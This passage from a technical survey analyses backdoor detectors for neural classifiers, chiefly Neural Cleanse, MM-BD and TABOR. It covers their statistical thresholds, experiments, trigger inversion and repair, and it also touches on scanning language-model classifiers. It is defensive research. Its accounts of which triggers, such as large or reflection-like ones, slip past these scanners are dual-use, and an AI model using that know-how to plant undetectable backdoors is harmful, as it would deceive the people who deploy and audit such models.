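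*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* gives a broader check, with 50 scans of clean models per dataset (ten models, five random starts each). Neural Cleanse raised false alarms in 28% of scans on CIFAR-10, 38% on the 43 traffic signs and 90% on a 40-label subset of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. The calculation that assumes normally distributed scores predicts 21%, 63% and 60%. It is right that false alarms are far more common than 5%, but it doesn't explain the large difference between the traffic signs and TinyImageNet, which have nearly the same number of labels.

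One likely reason is that clean labels differ systematically, not just by chance. The same paper points out that a class with strong or unusual features can get an extreme score in a clean model. If a few classes are much easier to reach than the rest, their masks will be small in every model trained on that dataset, and correcting for the number of labels will not remove these outliers.

### Two labels, or three

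In a model with only two labels, a threshold of 2 can never flag a label, however small its trigger is. Suppose the norms are 5 and 500. The median is 252.5, so both norms are 247.5 away from it and the MAD is also 247.5. Each label then has an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Any two different norms give this same index, because each norm's distance from the median always equals the MAD. If the norms are identical, the index is zero divided by zero.

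With three labels, the index can vary, but it is unstable. The median is the middle norm, and the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring norms. For norms of 12, 60 and 62, the MAD is 2 and the smallest norm gets an index of 16.2. For norms of 12, 60 and 90, the MAD is 30 and the smallest norm gets 1.08, so changing the third norm reverses the verdict on the first label. Three fairly similar norms can also produce a false alarm. For norms of 50, 60 and 61, the smallest gets an index of 6.7.

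If three clean norms come from the same normal distribution, the rule flags the smallest about 23% of the time. With a known median and spread, it would do so about 7% of the time. The rate is higher partly because the MAD tends to be too small. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) simulated normal samples of 2 to 100 values and found that the scaled MAD matches the standard deviation only in large samples. In small samples it is seriously biased, and for three values it averages only about two-thirds of the true standard deviation. Dividing by a correction factor for the sample size removes this bias, but Neural Cleanse scales the MAD by 1.4826 whatever the number of labels.

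The MAD also varies from sample to sample. For normally distributed values, its typical random error is roughly 37% with ten labels, 18% with 43 and 3% with 1,283. An index of 2.2 on a ten-label model could easily have been 1.7 or 3 if the clean norms had been slightly different. More labels make the MAD more reliable, but they also create more chances for a false alarm.

Many classifiers have only two labels, such as those that decide whether a patient has a disease. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) introduces a method for these classifiers that scores each label separately. To check label B, the defender takes a clean image of label A and searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify it as B. They apply the same change to the other A images and record which of them also switch to B.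 They repeat the search from new random starts until four searches in a row add no new images to the record, and do the same for every other A image. B's score is the share of other images that switch, averaged over all the A images.

In a clean model, the smallest change for one image should usually fail on another. In a backdoored model, the search tends to find something like the trigger, which works on nearly all of them. The dividing line is one half. Take two random A images, and let *p* be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and *q* the probability that neither does. In all remaining cases the change works in one direction only, which contributes half, so

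$$\text{score}=p+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p-q)=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)$$

The score exceeds one half exactly when *p* is larger than *q*. Xiang and colleagues assume that *q* is larger in clean models, and they support this with tests on 50 pairs of images in each of six clean models. For most pairs, a change that worked on both images had to be larger than the change either one needed alone.

With Neural Cleanse's patch search, the score identified every infected label in 103 of 105 backdoored two-label models and wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean ones. Mask norms also separated infected from clean labels fairly well within each dataset, but the best cutoff differed between datasets, partly because larger images have larger masks. A defender with no reference models for the same task wouldn't know which cutoff to use.

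### Order-statistic p-values

For models with enough labels, the main alternative to the MAD still compares labels with each other but also accounts for how many there are. The defender sets aside the most extreme score, fits a probability distribution to the rest, and calculates the probability that the most extreme of that many clean labels would score at least as high. The fitted distribution is called the null distribution because it describes the scores expected without a backdoor.

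Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, give the simplest version. Their score for a label is the largest lead it can get over every other label on any input, so a large value is suspicious. A defender using mask norms would take reciprocals first, which turns the smallest norm into the largest score. If *H* is the cumulative null distribution, *H*(*r*) is the probability that one clean label scores below *r*. With *r*max as the largest score among *K* labels, the p-value is

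$$p=1-H(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

and the method reports a backdoor if *p* is below 0.05. The exponent raises the bar as the number of labels grows. To be flagged in a ten-label model, the top score must be so high that a single clean label would reach it less than 0.57% of the time. With 1,283 labels, the limit is 0.004%. (The largest of *K* clean scores would strictly call for an exponent of *K*. With ten labels, the difference raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 5.5%.)

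The 5% guarantee depends on several assumptions. The clean scores must be independent and come from a single distribution. The defender must have chosen the right family for that distribution, such as the gamma family, which has a long tail towards large values, and must have enough labels to fit it. At most one label can be infected, because a second infected label's score would be treated as clean and widen the null distribution.

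Setting aside the top score also creates a problem when the model is clean. The top score is then just the highest of the ordinary ones, and removing it makes ordinary scores look less spread out than they are. If the 12 in the ten-label example were 45, its anomaly index would be 2.07, which is borderline. But a gamma curve fitted to the reciprocals of the other nine norms would give it a p-value of about 0.003, which looks like strong evidence.

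In their 2020 paper, Xiang and colleagues correct for this. They search for a separate trigger for each pair of source and target labels, which gives *K*(*K* − 1) scores, or 90 for ten labels. Each score is the reciprocal of the size of the change. A backdoor with one target label can affect up to *K* − 1 of these pairs, so they set aside the nine largest scores and fit a gamma distribution to the other 81. But they fit it as the part of the distribution that lies below the smallest of the nine, leaving room for clean scores above that point. The p-value then has the same form with *K*(*K* − 1) as the exponent:

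$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

where *G* is the full null distribution recovered from the fit. Leaving out the extreme scores turned out to be essential. When they fitted the null to all 90, detection of their three kinds of backdoor fell from 92%, 92% and 100% to 48%, 44% and 52%, because the infected pairs had stretched the distribution meant to expose them.

Having 90 scores instead of ten is itself an advantage. Xiang and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse's *K* − 1 clean norms may be too few for a reliable judgement. Their method raised no false alarms on the 25 clean CIFAR-10 models at a threshold of 0.05.

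That record did not hold in the later class-subspace tests. The 2020 method wrongly flagged 38% of clean scans on CIFAR-10, 58% on traffic signs and none on TinyImageNet, while MM-BD flagged 14%, 24% and 22%. Both methods have a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The formula corrects for the number of labels but not for a poorly fitting null distribution, and it can't distinguish a naturally easy class from an infected one.

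*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which scans language models used as classifiers, still uses MM-BD's p-value and its 0.05 threshold when there are at least five labels. With fewer labels, it reports a backdoor if the suspected label's probability, averaged over test inputs, exceeds that of the correct label by more than 0.9. The scanner has two versions, each tested on ten clean models per task. On a seven-label task, where the null distribution is estimated from only six scores, the first version wrongly flagged one model and the second flagged two. On a two-label task, the first flagged none and the second flagged one.

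## What did the first Neural Cleanse experiments show?

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored image classifiers and their clean counterparts, and it classified every model correctly. In each backdoored model, it also gave the target label the smallest mask norm. But it was less reliable at finding the attacker's trigger, and on two of the six models it returned a patch that looked nothing like the planted one and was in a different part of the image.

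### The models

Wang and colleagues trained four of the backdoored models themselves with the BadNets method, picking each target label at random. The other two came from Liu and colleagues, who had made them with the Trojan Attack.

| Model | Layers | Image size | Planted trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 28 × 28 | 4 × 4 white square (2.0% of the image) | 99.9% |
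| GTSRB | 8 | 32 × 32 | 4 × 4 white square (1.6%) | 97.4% |
| YouTube Face | 8 | 55 × 47 | 5 × 5 white square (1.0%) | 97.2% |
| PubFig | 16 | 224 × 224 | 24 × 24 white square (1.1%) | 97.0% |
| Trojan Square | 16 | 224 × 224 | Coloured square (7%) | 99.9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 16 | 224 × 224 | Text and a symbol (7%) | 97.6% |

Each BadNets model had a clean counterpart trained with the same settings. The two Trojan models shared one, because Liu and colleagues made both from the same face recognizer, so there were only five clean models. The PubFig models also started from a VGG-Face network, and Wang and colleagues retrained only its last four layers. Half of the backdoored models (the PubFig model and the two Trojan models) are therefore closely related.

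### Detection and false flags

Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3 and every clean model had one below 2, so the threshold of 2 separated them. In each backdoored model, the infected label's mask norm was far below the median and smaller than any clean label's.

This ranking is unlikely to be a coincidence, even with so few models. If a backdoor had no effect on the norms, a randomly chosen target label would have the smallest norm one time in 10 on MNIST, one in 43 on GTSRB, one in 65 on PubFig and one in 1,283 on YouTube Face. The chance of this happening on all four datasets is about one in 36 million, so the planted squares clearly made their target labels easier to reach.

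Besides the 23 false flags on the backdoored YouTube Face model, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged one label in Trojan Square. A faster version of the scan wrongly flagged only nine labels on YouTube Face and gave almost the same anomaly index (3.92 instead of 3.91). The false flags didn't change the verdict on either model, but the full scan left 24 candidates for the YouTube Face target label. The true target was the one with the smallest norm.

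Wang and colleagues argue that the false flags are not a problem in practice. The flagged labels are more vulnerable than the others, so the warning is useful. A defender can also repair all the flagged labels, and repairing the wrongly flagged ones lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

The first argument has some merit. Tao and colleagues compare the natural backdoors they found in clean models to ordinary software vulnerabilities, which can be dangerous even though nobody created them on purpose. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. An attacker who found such a trigger could use it.

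But the argument is mainly useful to a defender who intends to keep and repair the model. Someone deciding whether to reject a model, or whether to accuse its supplier of tampering, needs to know if the weakness was deliberate. The false flags did not harm that decision in these experiments, because all 24 were in models that had backdoors.

### Did the search recover the triggers?

The inverted triggers were all smaller than the planted ones but worked at least as well, with attack success rates above 97.5%. The last column of the table compares the two triggers' effects inside the network. Wang and colleagues listed the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most to each trigger. The column shows the share of each list that also appears on the other, converted from the ratio of intersection to union that they reported.

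| Model | Planted mask norm | Inverted mask norm | Inverted as share of planted | Top neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 89% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 94% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 74% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 87% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 19% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 21% |

In the four BadNets models, the inverted trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted square and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, and in the colour models many weren't white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. The network may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the square, so a slightly different patch can work better. The size penalty also removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need, as it removed a third of the paint from the attacker's trigger in the five-pixel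 toy model. The large square in PubFig probably had many such pixels, since neighbouring white pixels in a high-resolution image add little to one another.

In the two Trojan models, the inverted triggers differed from the planted ones in location and appearance. The inverted trigger was at least ten times smaller than the planted one in Trojan Square, but the mask was only about six times smaller in Trojan Watermark. Wang and colleagues incorrectly say that both were at least ten times smaller.

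The Neural Cleanse paper attributes the mismatch between the recovered and original triggers to how the Trojan Attack retrains the network. The retraining is built around one chosen neuron but also changes others, so many patches can lead to the target label, and the search returns the smallest it can find. No label in the clean version of the face recognizer had an anomaly index above 2, which suggests that the retraining created this weakness.

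The difference matters when a defender uses the inverted trigger to remove the backdoor. One method Wang and colleagues tried was pruning, which sets the output of selected neurons to zero, starting with those that respond most to the inverted trigger. In the GTSRB model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer stopped both the inverted trigger and the attacker's original almost completely, and accuracy fell by about five points. In Trojan Square, the same pruning cut the inverted trigger's success rate to 10.1%, so a defender who had only that trigger would have thought the model was nearly safe. But the original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images.

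Neural Cleanse also tested a filter that rejects any input that strongly activates the neurons used by the inverted trigger. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in each BadNets model, but 4.3% in one Trojan model and 28.5% in the other.

Even a simple patch attack can leave a model with many working triggers. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a 3 × 3 patch in a CIFAR-10 classifier and ran trigger inversion repeatedly from different random starts. The inverted triggers varied a lot between runs, and many had a higher success rate than the attacker's. When the planted trigger was a checkerboard, the model also responded to the checkerboard with its black and white squares swapped.

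Neural Cleanse therefore finds a trigger that works, which may differ from the one the attacker planted. This is enough to detect a backdoor, because the shortcut argument only requires that some small patch works, but it is weak evidence of what the attacker's trigger looks like. The two triggers were close when the planted one was a white square in the corner, but a defender who doesn't know the planted trigger has no way to check.

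### How large a trigger can it detect?

When only one label is infected, the clean labels largely determine the median and the MAD, and therefore the cutoff for flagging a label. The size of the planted trigger is only an upper limit on the infected label's norm, so detection isn't guaranteed if the trigger is larger than the cutoff.

In the earlier ten-label example, the cutoff was a norm of about 45.7. A perfect search would always flag a 6 × 6 trigger, which has a norm of 36. A 7 × 7 trigger has a norm of 49, so it could go undetected unless a smaller patch also activated the backdoor.

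Wang and colleagues tested triggers of different sizes on GTSRB, using white squares from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16. The inverted trigger grew with the planted one. When the square was larger than 14 × 14, or 19% of the image, the infected label's norm no longer stood out from the clean labels' norms, and the index fell below 2. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face.

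The Neural Cleanse paper attributes the difference to the number of labels. With more labels, clean labels tend to need larger patches, which raises the cutoff. That explanation fits YouTube Face, but GTSRB has more than four times as many labels as MNIST and almost the same limit, so other things must matter too, such as how different the classes look.

Wang and colleagues point out that a person can easily see a patch covering a fifth of the picture, but they concede that an attacker might find a way to hide a large trigger. *Pick your Poison* describes such a trigger, a faint reflection over the image, like one in a window, that looks natural but has a large L1 norm. Neural Cleanse can reconstruct this trigger and still fail to flag the model, because its test measures only the size of the mask.

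### Noisy triggers and single-source backdoors

White squares are easy to describe, so they may be unusually easy for a gradient search to find. Wang and colleagues therefore planted squares of randomly coloured pixels in all four BadNets tasks, and Neural Cleanse detected all of them. It also worked on triangles, checkerboards and other shapes in GTSRB.

They also planted a class-conditional backdoor in an MNIST model, with a trigger that changes images of one digit into one other digit. They report that the pairwise search, which compares 90 norms for ten digits, found the backdoor. This is a single test on the easiest dataset, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would. (They also tried models with several infected labels or several triggers for one label, which cause problems of their own.)

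### Repair by unlearning

The most successful repair was to retrain the model to ignore the inverted trigger. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the clean training images (all of them for PubFig, which has few) and stamped the inverted trigger on a fifth of this sample. They kept the correct labels, so a stamped stop sign was still labeled a stop sign, whereas a BadNets attack changes the labels of stamped images to the attacker's target. They then trained the model on the sample for one pass.

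Neural Cleanse measured how often the attacker's original trigger still worked after retraining with the inverted trigger. For comparison, it repeated the retraining with the original trigger instead, and again with clean images only.

| Model | Before repair | After, inverted trigger | After, original trigger | After, clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
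| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Retraining with the inverted trigger reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in every model. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, on GTSRB. The Trojan models became more accurate because the retraining also undid some of the damage from the original attack.

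For the BadNets models, this is good evidence that the inverted triggers are useful, since retraining on clean images alone hardly weakened the backdoors. The Trojan results are much weaker evidence, because the same retraining removed most of one backdoor and all of the other. Unlearning could therefore succeed on those models even though the inverted triggers didn't resemble the planted ones.

Later experiments were less encouraging. Qiao and colleagues planted 51 black-and-white 3 × 3 patterns in CIFAR-10 models and repaired each model ten times, using a single inverted trigger each time. After repair, the original trigger's success rate ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%, depending on the pattern and the run. When they trained a generator to produce many working triggers and used those for the repair, the highest success rate was 5.9%. Their single-trigger search differed from Neural Cleanse in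 using a patch of known size and no size penalty, but the results suggest that a defender who retrains on one inverted trigger is partly relying on luck.

*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) compared a new repair method with six earlier defences, including Neural Cleanse, and found that each of these underperformed on at least three attacks. It also noted that CIFAR-10 models generally lose more accuracy than the traffic-sign models when retrained this way.

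A more basic objection is that a model can stop responding to the planted trigger and still have the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) gave the defender the attacker's exact trigger to use for unlearning. For most kinds of attack, this brought the trigger's success rate close to chance. They then altered each image separately, changing each pixel by at most an eighth of its range. They chose changes that would produce the target label and push the network's internal features in the same direction as the planted trigger had. The repaired model often still gave these images the target label. Models repaired by two other methods did so 63% to 87% of the time.

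This doesn't quite show that the backdoor survived. An attacker who can compute a separate change for every image can usually fool a clean model too, and matching the direction of the features doesn't completely rule out that this happened here. The pruned Trojan Square model is simpler evidence for the same concern, because the attacker's own fixed trigger kept working on it after the inverted trigger had mostly stopped.

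### What can six models establish?

If Neural Cleanse detects a fraction *r* of backdoored models, the probability that it detects six out of six is *r*⁶, which is about 5% for *r* = 0.61. At the usual 95% confidence level, the perfect score is therefore compatible with missing almost four backdoors in ten. The result for clean models is even less precise, since five clean models with no false alarms are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

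Medical researchers have the same difficulty with small trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends calculating the range of rates consistent with seeing no cases, instead of treating the risk as zero.

Even these wide ranges are valid only if the six models are a random sample of the models a defender will encounter, which they are not. Wang and colleagues chose the tasks, used a conspicuous square in the same corner of the image as the trigger for every BadNets model, and poisoned at least 10% of the training data. Their networks were also shallow by later standards, with at most 16 layers.

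Qiu, Ma and colleagues retested Neural Cleanse in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) and found that network depth mattered. They used code based on the original release to test four networks with 19 to 152 layers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of network and dataset. The triggers were simple white shapes that worked more than 99% of the time. They covered about 3.5% of the image, far below the size limit that Wang and colleagues had found on GTSRB. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one of the eight combinations, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two combinations and neither model in the other five.

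Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks use more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. They tested only one pair of models per combination, so they can't give a precise detection rate either. But later tests on many more models also found rates well below six out of six.

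## How did TABOR change the objective and the score?

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported in *TABOR* that Neural Cleanse fails almost completely when the attacker varies the size, shape and position of the trigger. (Guo, Tondi and Barni, who wrote the overview of backdoor attacks, are a different group.) Like Neural Cleanse, their scanner searches for a mask and a pattern for each label and uses the MAD to look for outliers, but it uses different penalties to guide the search and computes a different score for each label before applying the MAD.

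TABOR has two versions. In November 2020, the same researchers and one new co-author published *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which keeps the name but drops most of the 2019 penalties and uses a different score. Comparisons with TABOR in other papers may refer to either version.

### Four kinds of unwanted trigger

For the 2019 version, Guo and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, ran trigger inversion on both, and looked at the results. Apart from good copies of the planted trigger, they found four kinds:

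- scattered triggers, with pixels spread all over the image
- overly large triggers, which typically didn't overlap the planted one
- blocking triggers, which had a plausible size and shape but covered the traffic sign itself
- overlaying triggers, which covered the planted trigger but were larger than it

An overlaying trigger still allows correct detection, but it poorly matches the trigger the attacker planted. The other three types can make a clean label look infected.

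The formula TABOR gives for this first search has no size penalty, so nothing stops the mask from growing, and one would expect large and scattered triggers. It isn't clear how often the full Neural Cleanse search would return them. Overlaying triggers are also hard to reconcile with the first Neural Cleanse tests, in which all six inverted triggers had a smaller mask norm than the planted ones.

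### The four penalties of 2019

TABOR adds four penalties to the usual cross-entropy for the target label. The first is meant to prevent overly large triggers:

$$R_1=\lambda_1\,E(m)+\lambda_2\,E(\Delta'),\qquad \Delta'=(1-m)\odot\Delta$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two grids position by position, so Δ′ is the part of the pattern outside the mask. *E* is an elastic net, the sum of the L1 norm and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Neural Cleanse penalizes only the L1 norm of the mask.

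In the 2020 paper, Guo and colleagues say that an elastic net gives sparser results than the L1 norm alone when images are large. The opposite seems more likely. A solid 4 × 4 square has an L1 norm of 16 and an L2 norm of 4, so its elastic net *E* is 20. A faint mask with 160 pixels at 0.1 has the same L1 norm but an L2 norm of only 1.3, so its *E* is 17.3. The L2 term therefore favours the faint, spread-out mask.

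The penalty on Δ′ partly makes up for this. A white pixel with a mask value of 0.1 counts as 90% outside the mask. The search can reduce the penalty by darkening the pixel or by raising its mask value. With the weights used for GTSRB, a solid white pixel adds much less to the total than a faint one. But the penalty also darkens colours that the mask isn't using yet, so the search can miss a useful pixel, as it can in Neural Cleanse.

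The second penalty is for scattered triggers:

$$R_2=\lambda_3\,s(m)+\lambda_4\,s(\Delta'),\qquad s(m)=\sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1})^2+\sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j})^2$$

The function *s* adds up the squared differences between neighbouring values. A solid 4 × 4 square in the corner of the image has eight places where a masked pixel touches an unmasked one, so *s* is 8. Scattering the same 16 pixels singly across the image raises *s* to 64. Faint pixels add little to *s* because squaring shrinks small differences. For example, 160 isolated pixels at 0.1 give an *s* of 6.4, less than the solid square.

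For blocking triggers, TABOR blanks out the masked area of each clean image and checks whether the model still recognizes what is left:

$$R_3=\lambda_5\,\ell\big(y,\,f(x\odot(1-m))\big)$$

Here *y* is the correct label of the image *x*. If the mask covers the traffic sign, the model can't identify the sign and the loss is high. The loss also penalizes a patch that replaces the whole picture, which would otherwise work for any label.

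The last penalty is for overlaying triggers, and it borrows an idea from explainable AI. Some methods explain a prediction by looking for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce it. They use a second mask *m*₁, black out everything outside it, and minimize the loss on the remainder. In a stamped image, the pixels that produce the target label should be the trigger itself, so Guo and colleagues set *m*₁ equal to *m*. What remains of the stamped image is then

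$$x'\odot m \;=\; x\odot(1-m)\odot m\;+\;\Delta\odot m\odot m$$

If every mask value is 0 or 1, then (1 − *m*)*m* is 0 and *m*² is *m*, so only *m* ⊙ Δ is left. The penalty becomes

$$R_4=\lambda_6\,\ell\big(t,\,f(m\odot\Delta)\big)$$

The trigger must produce the target label *t* when shown alone on a black background. This should discourage triggers that rely on the rest of the image. However, an ordinary picture of the target class would also meet this condition. In a clean model, a patch that resembles a small stop sign could meet it for the label "stop", so meeting it is weak evidence that somebody planted the trigger.

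### Adjusting six weights at once

Neural Cleanse adjusts one weight during the search, and TABOR adjusts six. The procedure is:

1. Start all six weights at small values, so that the penalties have little influence at first.
2. Run the search, stamp the resulting trigger on clean images, and measure how many the model misclassifies.
3. If the rate reaches a chosen threshold, multiply every weight by a fixed factor. Otherwise, divide every weight by that factor.
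4. Repeat until no penalty changes by more than a small tolerance from one round to the next.

Guo and colleagues list these weights for their 2019 experiments. LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) is a collection of face photographs.

| Weight | What it penalizes | GTSRB | ImageNet and LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ1 | Size of the mask | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| λ2 | Colours outside the mask | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| λ3 | Scattered mask | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
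| λ4 | Scattered colours outside the mask | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| λ5 | Blocking the object | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| λ6 | Trigger failing on its own | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |

The blocking penalty, weighted by λ5, probably had little effect in practice. At the listed values, it would add less than 0.000005 to the objective even if the model did very badly on the blanked images, with a cross-entropy of 4.6. The automatic adjustment changes all six weights by the same factor, so λ6 stays 10,000 times as large as λ5. Raising λ5 to 0.01 would also raise λ6 to 100, and the trigger-alone penalty would then far outweigh the main loss. trojanvision's *model_inspection*, a third-party implementation of TABOR, has the same default weights as the GTSRB column, except that it sets λ5 to 0.

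Guo and colleagues report that they found the best settings by hand, though small changes barely affected detection. The size penalty they chose for ImageNet was 1,000 times the one for GTSRB. A defender with a single suspicious model doesn't know the right answer, so they can't tune the settings this way.

### A score with five terms

When the search is over, Neural Cleanse compares the labels by mask norm. The 2019 TABOR instead gives each label the score

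$$A=\log\frac{\lVert F\rVert_1}{d^2}+\log\frac{s(F)}{d(d-1)}-\log a_{\text{att}}-\log a_{\text{crop}}-\log a_{\text{exp}}$$

and applies the MAD to these scores. A low score is suspicious. *F* is a grid with a 1 wherever *m* ⊙ Δ is above 0 and a 0 elsewhere, and *d* is the width of the image. The first term measures the size of the trigger and the second how scattered it is. The other three terms correspond to the things the search tried to achieve:

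- *a*<sub>att</sub> is the attack success rate
- *a*<sub>crop</sub> is the model's accuracy after the trigger area has gone from the image
- *a*<sub>exp</sub> is the rate at which the important pixels alone produce the target label

For example, a 4 × 4 white square in the corner of a 32 × 32 image covers 16 of 1,024 pixels and has an *s*(*F*) of 8. With all three rates at 100%, its score is about −9.0. A set of 160 isolated pixels, with an attack success rate of 99% and an accuracy of 60% on the blanked images, scores about −1.8. Size and scatter account for 6.7 of the difference, and the three rates account for 0.5.

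Taking the logarithm of each norm before applying the MAD may help as much as TABOR's extra terms. In the earlier example with a long tail of large norms, it would raise the cutoff from about 2 to about 24, enough to flag a planted 4 × 4 square. Neither paper compares TABOR with this change, which is much simpler.

The formula can also give an infinite score. If the important pixels are just the trigger, then *m* ⊙ Δ is the same picture whichever image the trigger was on, so *a*<sub>exp</sub> can only be 0 or 1, and the score is infinite when *a*<sub>exp</sub> is 0. One infinite score does no harm, because it only makes that label look clean, but if more than half of the labels have infinite scores, the median is infinite too.

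### Do triggers sit in corners?

Guo and colleagues restricted the 2019 version of TABOR to triggers that are geometric shapes or common symbols in the corner of the image. They argue that a trigger in the middle would probably hide something important, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, and a person might notice.

Several well-known backdoors don't fit this description. Gu and colleagues put triggers about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of traffic signs. They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, and each made the model classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The triggers in TrojAI's first round were also on the surface of the sign. They were polygons of a single colour, according to *image-classification-jun2020*, the dataset description from NIST, the US standards institute.

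Triggers placed off the face can be less effective against face recognizers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested earrings, bandanas and sunglasses as triggers for a face recognizer. The attack success rate was 98% or 99% when the trigger was on the face, but 69% to 81% when it was off the face, because the recognizer relied mainly on facial features.

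TABOR's formulas allow more triggers than the argument behind them does. None of the four penalties depends on where the patch is. The blocking penalty only requires that the model still recognize the object with the patch blanked out, and a small sticker at the bottom of a stop sign would usually meet that requirement. A bigger difficulty in the TrojAI images is that the sign changes position and size between pictures, and the polygon moves with it. TABOR and Neural Cleanse both search for one mask in a fixed position, so they can't reproduce such a trigger exactly.

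Removing a patch by setting its pixels to 0 also causes problems for dark triggers. In the 2019 ImageNet tests, half of the planted triggers were black squares. If 0 means black, setting the masked area to 0 adds the attacker's trigger to the image, so the blocking penalty penalizes the correct mask. A purely black trigger also has no pixels above 0, so *F* is empty and the score is undefined. Guo and colleagues report good results on these models, so presumably their code represents black differently or the search settled on other colours.

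### Are masks binary?

The simplification behind *R*₄ assumes that every mask value is 0 or 1. A gradient search needs values in between, where the simplified expression no longer equals the full one. At a mask value of 0.5, the full expression leaves a quarter of the original pixel plus a quarter of the pattern's colour, while the simplified one leaves none of the original pixel and half of the colour. A defender can still use *R*₄ to test whether the faded trigger works on its own, but it is no longer the explanation method that Guo and colleagues started from.

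The score has a similar problem. If TABOR computed its mask values with the tanh formula from Neural Cleanse, they would never be exactly 0, so even a pixel with a value near 0 would count as a full pixel in *F*. The masks would need rounding first, and the choice of cutoff would affect the size measured for every label.

A binary mask can't represent some triggers. The faint reflection in *Pick your Poison* mixes with the whole image instead of replacing part of it, so its natural mask has small values almost everywhere. The second TrojAI round, described in NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, also used Instagram filters as triggers, including one that turns the picture sepia. A filter computes each new colour from the old one, but a binary mask with a fixed pattern ignores the old colour wherever it changes the image, so it can't imitate a filter across different images. A fractional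 mask can imitate it a little better because it keeps some of the original.

### What changed in 2020?

The 2020 version keeps only the first of the four penalties, the elastic net on the mask and on the colours outside it, so it has two weights instead of six. It drops the penalties for scattered and blocking triggers. Guo and colleagues describe only two kinds of problem in this version, overly large and overlaying triggers, although they still say in their discussion that the objective assumes triggers don't block key objects.

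The trigger-alone penalty has become a separate pruning step. After the search has returned a mask *m* and a pattern Δ for a label, TABOR stamps them on clean images to get *x′* and looks for a second mask *m̂* that minimizes

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}\;\ell\big(t,\,f(x'\odot\hat m)\big)+\lambda\,E(\hat m)$$

This blacks out everything outside *m̂* and looks for the smallest area that still produces the target label. Because the same *m̂* has to work for all the images, pixels from the original photographs, which differ from image to image, rarely help. So *m̂* should shrink to the part of the trigger that causes the misclassification. The final trigger is *m̂* ⊙ Δ.

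The new score has two terms:

$$A=\log\frac{\lVert m\rVert_1-\lVert\hat m\rVert_1}{d^2}-\log a_{\text{att}}$$

The first term measures how much the pruning removed. Guo and colleagues expect pruning to remove less from a real trigger than from a false one, and the real trigger to have a higher attack success rate. Both differences would give the real trigger a lower score.

If pruning removes nothing, the first term is the logarithm of 0, which is undefined. A perfect reconstruction would cause this, because it has no surplus pixels to prune. The second mask could also have a larger norm than the first, since the formula doesn't confine it to the original area, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined too. Adding a small constant can avoid the problem, but the score for a label with nothing to prune then depends mostly on that constant.

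The score also no longer measures mask size directly. Suppose pruning cuts one mask from 20 pixels to 16 and another from 200 to 199, and both have the same attack success rate. On a 32 × 32 image, the first term is −5.5 for the small mask and −6.9 for the large one, so the 200-pixel trigger looks more suspicious. This may help with large planted triggers, which Neural Cleanse tends to miss. But the score now depends on both the original search and the pruning search finding good minima.

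### The results on 100 backdoored models

Guo and colleagues trained 20 backdoored models and one clean model on each of five datasets. Each backdoored model had a single BadNets backdoor, and the triggers varied in shape, size and location. In the 2019 tests on GTSRB and ImageNet, the triggers were plain squares and Firefox logos placed in different corners. They ranged from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 pixels on GTSRB and from 20 × 20 to 100 × 100 on ImageNet. The ImageNet models used only 50 of the dataset's classes.

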